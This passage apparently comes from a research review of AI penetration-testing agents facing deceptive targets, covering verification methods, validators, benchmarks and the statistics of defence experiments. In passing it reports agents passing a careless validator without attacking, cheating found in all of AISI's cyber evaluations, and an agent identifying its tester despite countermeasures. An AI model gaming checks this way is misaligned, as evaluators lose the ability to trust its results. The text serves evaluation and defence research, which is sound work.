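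Containers can also have flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that an attacker who finds a flaw in the container software or the operating system could escape to the host machine. Even a container without flaws doesn't stop the agent from treating a decoy as real.

### Differential tests

In a differential test, the agent changes one thing and compares the replies. It might compare an injection attempt with an ordinary request, or send the same request from another account, to another page or in a new session. The control requests that made ARTEX suspect a decoy were tests of this kind.

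The agent also needs to know how much replies vary on their own. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes how XBOW, a company that builds penetration-testing agents, checks for cache poisoning. This flaw lets an attacker make a website store a bad page and serve it to other visitors. XBOW's program sends the normal request ten times and discards replies that vary. It then sends the altered request, which should produce an error. Finally, it repeats the normal request to see whether the website has stored the error page.

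For SQL injection, XBOW can ask the agent for two requests that should make the database pause, one for a second and the other for five. A program sends both and compares how long the replies take. This might work against a proxy like ATOBench's, which changes the status and contents of a reply but doesn't disguise how long the application took. A defender who expects a timing test could delay replies to hide the difference or create a false one.

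The ATOBench proxy also missed some SQL injections because it searched the raw text of each request without decoding it. Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues confirmed that an injection in a different encoding got past the rule and still logged in through the same page, because the shop decoded the text. An agent could therefore have tested for concealment by sending two requests that the application would process the same way but a filter might not. None of the 75 agents recovered the proof, which shows how hard it is to choose the right comparison without knowing the defender's rule.

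An agent can open a new session to check whether the target treats a known attacker differently. Roh and colleagues' router sends a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application. If an agent changes a user's profile in its first session, then logs in as the same user from a new address and finds the profile unchanged, the two sessions may be connected to different copies. This test works only if the defender fails to link the sessions.

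### Confirmation from outside the target

An agent that believes it can run commands on a target can test this by instructing the target to contact a server that the tester controls. If the server receives a message, known as a callback, that is better evidence that the command ran than a success message in the target's output. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* used callbacks to distinguish real machines from honeypots, but under a threat model in which the honeypots could not send messages out.

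The tester controls the server that receives a callback but not the machine that sends it. The agent's command contains the server's address and any code the message must carry, so a defender who reads the command can send a convincing callback from a decoy. A missing callback doesn't reliably indicate a decoy, since real servers may also block outgoing traffic.

A stronger check uses a secret that the agent has never sent to the target. In XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the application's owner generates a long random value and stores it where the test account shouldn't be able to read it, such as in a private database table. XBOW gives the part of its system that runs the test only the value's location and hash. If an agent returns a value with the same hash, it has almost certainly obtained the real secret, because guessing it is practically impossible. XBOW calls these secrets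 canary tokens, but "marker" is a clearer term here because they confirm a finding and don't need to raise an alarm.

Dolan-Gavitt's team planted markers in applications from Docker Hub, a public software library, and also used checks that needed no marker. The project led to 174 vulnerability reports. Dolan-Gavitt found markers fairly resistant to cheating, but they mainly suit flaws that expose private information. A marker wouldn't directly prove, for example, that an intruder can delete someone's order. An agent can also retrieve a marker without finding a flaw, because some home storage applications deliberately let users read any file on the server.

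### One claimed flaw, three checks

Suppose an agent logs in to a shop as customer A, requests customer B's order, and receives it. The agent claims that the shop doesn't check who owns an order.

The agent first sends the request again. It then logs in as B, another test account, places a new order with an unusual delivery note and tries to read the note as A. As a control, it requests the order without logging in, in case the shop makes orders public. For the last check, the owner puts a random marker in one of customer C's orders. The tester receives only the order number and a hash of the marker, and the agent tries to read the order as A.

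| Check | Success on an honest target shows | Success on a lying target could mean | Refusal from a lying target could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | The first reply was not a random error | The decoy has stored its fake order | The target hides every successful read |
| Use a second account | A can read what B wrote | The defender copied B's note into a fake reply | The target hides reads between the test accounts |
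| Read the owner's marker | A can read C's private order | The defender had access to the marker and returned it | The target removed the marker from the reply |

The second account exposes a decoy prepared in advance, because the defender couldn't have known what B would write. A defender who watches the traffic can still avoid detection, since B's note passed through the target before A asked for it.

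The marker closes that gap if the defender can't read C's order, because a decoy with no access to the real records can't produce the value. An intruder who controls the shop's database can read the order and return the correct value, so the owner has to consider which parts of the system the intruder may have reached.

The marker is much less useful if the shop refuses the request. The owner can then check the application's logs or send the same request from inside the network, bypassing any proxy that might alter the reply. If that request returns the order, the flaw is real and something between the application and the agent hid it.

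### Separate validators

An agent that has spent hours on an attack may be a poor judge of whether it worked. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes an agent that he and a partner built to find vulnerabilities for rewards. About 80% of its early findings were false. After they added a second bot whose only task was to disprove findings, the false share fell to about 60%.

That drop is larger than it looks. Out of 100 findings, 20 would have been real and 80 false. If the validator kept all the real ones, it must have removed 50 of the false ones, so that 30 of the remaining 50 findings, or 60%, were false. The pair eventually recorded 126 findings and counted 112 as real, although this total includes some still under review. The higher success rate suggests that the pair, or some other check, removed many more false findings before submission.

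Other developers try to make the validator more independent. For AI systems that review source code, Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and another to validate them. The reviewer in *Automation-Exploit* (2026) writes no attack code and compares each claimed break-in with the logs, output and error messages. Such a reviewer can catch an agent that misread its evidence, but if the target falsified the output, the reviewer reads the same false evidence.

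MAPTA's validation agent runs the attack again and looks for a concrete effect, such as access to private data. David and Gervais acknowledge that it can wrongly reject a flaw that appears only under different conditions, or wrongly accept intended behaviour as a flaw. MAPTA solved 76.9% of the 104 challenges in XBOW's benchmark, but those runs used a single agent and accepted a captured flag as proof, so the score doesn't measure the validator's accuracy.

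Dolan-Gavitt argues that a language model shouldn't make the final decision on whether a vulnerability is real, because real vulnerabilities are so rare that even a very accurate model would produce mostly false positives. An agent's honeypot warnings are often wrong for the same reason when honeypots are rare. XBOW therefore asks its agents for specific evidence and checks it with conventional code. According to XBOW (2026), most of its validators work this way, but it checks complex flaws in an application's business rules against a threat model it generates.

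To prove that an attacker can read files on a server, XBOW could accept a request that returns one well-known file, but a fake might pass. It could instead require a program that retrieves any file by name, which is harder to fake but would exclude some real flaws. XBOW's agents also learned to exploit careless checks. One validator was supposed to confirm that a website would run an attacker's code, but it accepted an address that was itself a piece of code, so the agent could pass without attacking the website.

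Most of this evidence concerns agents that made mistakes on ordinary targets. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Without the Noise*, for example, describes a test in which the company altered its own agent to make more false claims. A deceptive target makes validation harder. AgentSnare stores the facts about its decoy, so a validator that replays a finding there would probably see the same fake success. Replaying findings also can't recover a flaw that the agent left out of its report because the target misled it. To catch either error, the validator needs a source of information the first agent didn't have.

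### Why outside access has a limit

The earlier probability example showed that repeated refusals can't expose a target that always hides proof. Bayes' rule extends this to every kind of test:

odds of a flaw after the tests = odds before × P(replies | flaw) / P(replies | no flaw)

A defender who controls every reply can send the same replies whether or not the flaw exists. Those replies are then equally likely in both cases, so the tests don't change the odds that the flaw exists. Varying the requests, accounts and sessions doesn't help, because the defender controls those replies too. A marker changes the odds only because a defender who can't read it has almost no chance of returning the right value.

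Few defenders can imitate an application this well. They have to anticipate the agent's tests and keep every reply consistent, and many decoys in earlier experiments didn't meet these requirements. Differential tests are therefore still worth running, but a target can pass them and still be deceptive.

A tester with the owner's permission can check the target's replies against other evidence. The owner can plant markers, provide source code and server logs, list the decoys, or let the tester connect directly to the application. When David and Gervais used MAPTA to test ten open-source applications, they had the source code and ran each application on their own systems, so no outside defender controlled the replies. A local copy can show that the code has a flaw, but the version a company runs may have different settings.

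An intruder can't ask the owner for any of this. It can sometimes check a stolen item elsewhere, for example by trying a cloud password with the cloud provider, but a working password may still be a canary. After breaking in, the intruder could also read the server's files and logs, but if the server is a decoy, the defender controls those too.

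## How robustness to deception is measured

A system owner who relies on a penetration-testing agent needs to know how often it will reach the right conclusion when the target's replies are false. Most benchmarks for these agents can't measure this because they only give the agent genuine replies.

### Benchmarks with honest targets

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 33 vulnerable systems, 22 modelled on course exercises and 11 on published flaws in real software. An agent solves a task by capturing a flag, and it earns partial credit for reaching milestones. One of the easier tasks has eight milestones. The agent has to find the machine, identify its login service, guess a weak password, log in, notice that the account can run commands as administrator, become administrator, read the flag and submit it. An agent that stops after the fifth milestone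 gets a progress rate of 62.5%.

The agent would get that score whether it didn't know what to do next or gave up because it believed a false reply. Other benchmarks have the same gap. According to Chen and colleagues, PentestEval divides a penetration test into stages and sets tasks for each one. CVE-Bench checks whether the agent damaged the real application. Both measure skill on a target that returns accurate evidence.

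The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which simulate whole networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a full attack on it takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. In April 2026, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore could not say whether the model it had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, could attack a well-defended system. Decoys are defensive tools, so the ranges presumably had none. In May, AISI still described the ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks".

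These ranges are also becoming too easy. A newer version of Mythos completed AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI plans ranges with intrusion-detection software and live responses to intrusions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, but no title or summary on its blog up to 26 October 2026 announced a finished one. In July, AISI described running models in a defended staging copy of its own cloud research platform, but their task was to find configuration mistakes.

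*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders that monitor and harden the network during the attack, then compares the same scenarios with and without them. This measures how well agents withstand defence in general. A defender can stop an agent by fixing a vulnerability, without giving it any false belief, so a lower success rate wouldn't show that the agent had been deceived.

### What each measure counts

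Experiments on deception have used several measures, and a result on one says little about the others.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent reaches its goal on the real target | Why the other runs failed, and what the agent reported |
| Credential capture | Runs in which the agent gives the defender a secret | Whether the attack on the real target succeeded anyway |
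| Decoy absorption (Delay) | The share of tool calls that go to a decoy | What the agent achieved with the remaining calls |
| Honeypot identification | Honeypots that the agent labels correctly | False alarms on real systems, and what the agent does after the label |
| Grounded verification | Runs that end with a supported finding based on real evidence | Sound reports that the evidence was insufficient, and harm done during the attack |

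Even when measuring the attack success rate, evaluators need to check how the agent reached its goal, because an agent that takes the answer from the test set-up hasn't overcome a defence. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A defender's success also doesn't mean that the agent failed to verify a flaw. When ARTEX exploited Roh and colleagues' isolated copy of an application, the defender succeeded because the real application stayed safe. But the flaw ARTEX proved on the copy probably existed in the original too, and an owner could have used that finding to fix it.

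In ATOBench's login-token runs, by contrast, the defender could still have little protection even when an agent failed to verify the flaw. An intruder's agent that never noticed the missing password hash would still have had a working token.

### Matched runs and ability

Chen and colleagues designed their matched runs to isolate the effect of a false reply. They sent both runs in a pair through the same proxy, which altered replies in only one, so any delay from the proxy affected both. They also balanced the order of the two conditions, in case a model provider's service changed during the experiment.

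Matching doesn't account for differences in ability between models. GLM-5.2 verified the basket flaw in only two of its 15 native runs, so deception could hardly lower its score. If researchers ranked models by how little their scores fell, a model that never found anything would rank first.

Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated retention, the share of qualifying pairs of runs in which the agent still reached a grounded finding under deception. A pair qualifies if the agent demonstrated the ability in the native run and encountered the relevant reply in the altered run.

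For the basket flaw, 26 pairs qualified. The researchers had a usable outcome for the altered run in 21 of them, and the agent kept its finding in 13:

retention = 13 / 21 = 61.9%

With the five missing outcomes included, retention would be between 13/26 (50.0%), if the agent lost its finding in all five, and 18/26 (69.2%), if it kept its finding in all five. This range reflects only the missing data, not the uncertainty due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 21 known outcomes is 38.4% to 81.9%.

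Part of the 38.1% loss implied by a retention of 61.9% would probably have occurred without deception. Suppose a model proves a flaw in 60% of its native runs. If researchers select the successful runs and repeat them on the honest target, only about 60% of the repeats will succeed. A retention of 60% under deception would therefore show no effect.

Chen and colleagues do not report such repeats, but their counts for each model allow a rough estimate by arithmetic. For each native success, take that model's native success rate as the chance that it would succeed again, then average over all the successes. The five models verified the basket flaw 8, 2, 5, 9 and 10 times in 15 native runs each, which gives:

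(8² + 2² + 5² + 9² + 10²) / (15 × 34) = 274 / 510 ≈ 54%

| Flaw | Qualifying pairs | Known outcomes | Findings kept | Bounds for missing outcomes | Estimate for repeated native runs (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | 26 | 21 | 13 (61.9%) | 50.0% to 69.2% | 54% |
| Login token | 57 | 48 | 38 (79.2%) | 66.7% to 82.5% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 22 | 22 | 0 (0%) | 0% | 49% |

The estimates are probably somewhat low, because a pair counted only if the agent reached the relevant reply in its altered run. Even so, the basket figures show no clear harm from deception. The login-token figures suggest a modest loss, but only the SQL injection gap is too large for ordinary variation to explain.

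Retention also doesn't show how an agent lost its finding. In the ten login-token pairs where the agent lost its finding, nine altered runs ended without a resolved answer, and in the tenth the agent had the evidence but didn't report it. None of the ten ended with an unsupported claim of proof. An owner would probably prefer these outcomes to a confident false report, although retention counts all ten equally against the agent.

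### Who judges the reports

A person or a model has to decide whether the agent claims the flaw in each report and whether the trajectory supports that claim. Gioacchini and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' logs to award milestones, and allowed people to correct its mistakes. Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure.

Conventional software first determined from the logs whether the agent had obtained real evidence. Two separate instances of GLM-5.2 then read each of the 450 reports. To count a statement in a report as supported, they had to cite something else from the run, such as a logged reply. The researchers hid the tested model's name, the condition and the pair's identity from the judges. The judges agreed on 416 reports, and a third instance settled the other 34.

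Raw agreement can be misleading, because two judges who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the judges agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement (arithmetic) |
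|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report mention the flaw? | 96.0% | 0.747 | 84% |
| Does it present the flaw as verified? | 96.0% | 0.905 | 58% |
| Does the trajectory support the claim? | 93.6% | 0.904 | 33% |

The judges agreed equally often on the first two questions, but chance agreement was more likely on the first because most reports evidently mentioned the flaw. The high kappas for the other two questions are more reassuring because those answers determine the grounded verification rate.

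Agreement between two instances of one model doesn't show that they were right, because they may make the same mistakes. GLM-5.2 was also one of the five tested models, so it judged 90 reports it had written. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of favouritism, but a model might recognise its own style.

This makes the human audit more important. A cybersecurity expert reviewed all 450 reports without seeing the judges' decisions, rechecked any mismatch under the same rules, and set the final labels. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the expert initially disagreed with the judges. They also used only one expert, so they couldn't measure how often two people would disagree.

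### Which agents caused the drop in AgentTrap

AgentTrap's reduction in successful attacks, from 46 of 48 runs to 38, came mainly from CAI and PentestAgent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say it gave the most consistent reduction across agents of the three defences they tested. Adding up their counts for each agent shows how uneven the reduction was:

| Agent | Successes with no defence | Successes with AgentTrap | Successes lost |
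|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 |
| PentestAgent | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 |
| PentestGPT | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| Strix | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| AIDA, Claude Code, pentest-ai and PentAGI together | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0 |

CAI and PentestAgent account for six of the eight lost successes. Five of those six occurred when the two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

This concentration makes the total weaker evidence. If all 96 runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of this size about 3% of the time. But repeated runs of one agent tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to count agents rather than runs. Four agents did worse, four stayed the same and none did better. If the defence had no effect, each of the four differences would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight.

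AgentTrap probably affected CAI and PentestAgent, which also gave up their keys. But the overall success rate of 79.2% depends on the mix of agents Wang and colleagues tested. It would have been 42% with only CAI and PentestAgent, and 92% without them.

### How much AgentSnare's zero can prove

No attacker exploited a real flaw behind AgentSnare in any of the 60 pairs of model and application, compared with 29 pairs when no defence was in place. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. But a count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, since a defence that fails occasionally could also get through 60 trials. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval after *n* trials without a failure is:

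1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

The answer depends on what counts as a trial. The 60 pairs come from only 15 applications, each attacked by the same four models. If AgentSnare were badly suited to one application, several models might get past it there, so the pairs may not be independent. The following bounds are arithmetic from Wang and colleagues' counts:

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
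| Every pair, if all are independent | 60 | 6% |
| Only pairs that the model exploited without a defence | 29 | 12% |
| Applications | 15 | 22% |

The 6% bound is also too optimistic because the model failed even without a defence in 31 of the 60 pairs, so AgentSnare may have had nothing to stop. Removing those pairs, by the same reasoning as retention, doubles the bound. Counting applications instead of pairs raises it further, but the bound then applies to the share of applications that at least one of the four models might exploit.

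Wang and colleagues drew the 15 applications at random from CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, which makes the result more likely to hold for the rest of that benchmark. It is weaker evidence about a company's own software, or about attackers with more time or better information.

### Familiar targets, small samples and fixed budgets

Models may already know other test targets besides Juice Shop. CVE-Bench draws on a public catalogue, and AutoPenBench's real-world tasks all have an exploit in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit. Tests on well-known targets may make agents look harder to deceive than they would be on private software.

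An agent can also work out that it is being tested. AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and found that it could identify the institute by name, despite countermeasures. An agent that believes it is being tested has good reason to assume there is a flaw to find.

Small samples make the results for individual agents very uncertain. Each combination of agent, model and defence in the AgentTrap experiment had three runs. An agent that succeeds in all three could, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as low as 29%. Wang and colleagues plan to do many more runs and add other kinds of vulnerability.

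The agent's budget can determine whether a defence appears to prevent an attack or only delay it. Suppose an agent needs 150 calls to the real application to exploit a flaw, and half its calls always go to a decoy. It will fail with a budget of 200 calls but succeed with 300. ATOBench allowed 40 calls for SQL injection and AgentSnare allowed 200, while runs on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI found that raising compute limits changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

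### What the attacker knows, and who runs the test

The four main attackers in the AgentSnare experiment received no warning about decoys. Rouxii, which looked for them, exploited three of the 15 applications with no defence in place and none behind AgentSnare. This is weak evidence that AgentSnare protects against a suspicious attacker, because even if it made no difference, all three exploits would fall on the undefended side about one time in nine.

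Rouxii also had no specific information about AgentSnare. In the experiment, all 15 applications advertised the decoy's login through the same maintenance address, so an agent that knew the address might have avoided most of the deception. A defender could use a different address for each application, but only a test against an informed attacker would show whether that would be enough.

ATOBench has the opposite limitation, because it included no unwarned agents.

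The designers of most of these defences also tested them. They chose the targets, attackers and budgets, and they had time to fix problems they noticed during development. Such choices may help explain the conflicting results for CHeaT, both of which came from teams with their own systems to promote.

### Elements of a sound test

A more reliable test could use methods that already exist in separate experiments:

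1. Run each agent several times on the honest target before introducing deception, and use those runs to choose the tasks it can do. Then compare the altered runs with a fresh set of native runs, so that ordinary variation doesn't look like an effect of deception.
2. Ask an experienced human tester to look for the truth with the same tools, budget and altered replies. If the tester can't find it, "insufficient evidence" should count as the correct answer.
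3. Include some applications without the flaw and some networks without honeypots. ATOBench always contained the flaw, so it couldn't measure how often an agent would claim one that wasn't there.
4. Use many different applications, some of them unpublished, and calculate uncertainty from the number of applications. With no exploits at all, it would take 36 applications to bring the upper bound below 10%, and 72 to bring it below 5%.
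5. Test each agent without a warning, with a general warning and with a full description of the defence, and repeat the test at several budgets.
6. Report damage to the real target, wasted calls, lost secrets and the accuracy of the final report separately, with results for each agent as well as the total.
7. Score from logs wherever possible. Where judgement is necessary, use models that are not among those under test, have at least two people check a sample, and publish how often they disagree.
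8. Let a team with no stake in the defence choose the targets and attackers, and release the full trajectories so that others can recount the results.
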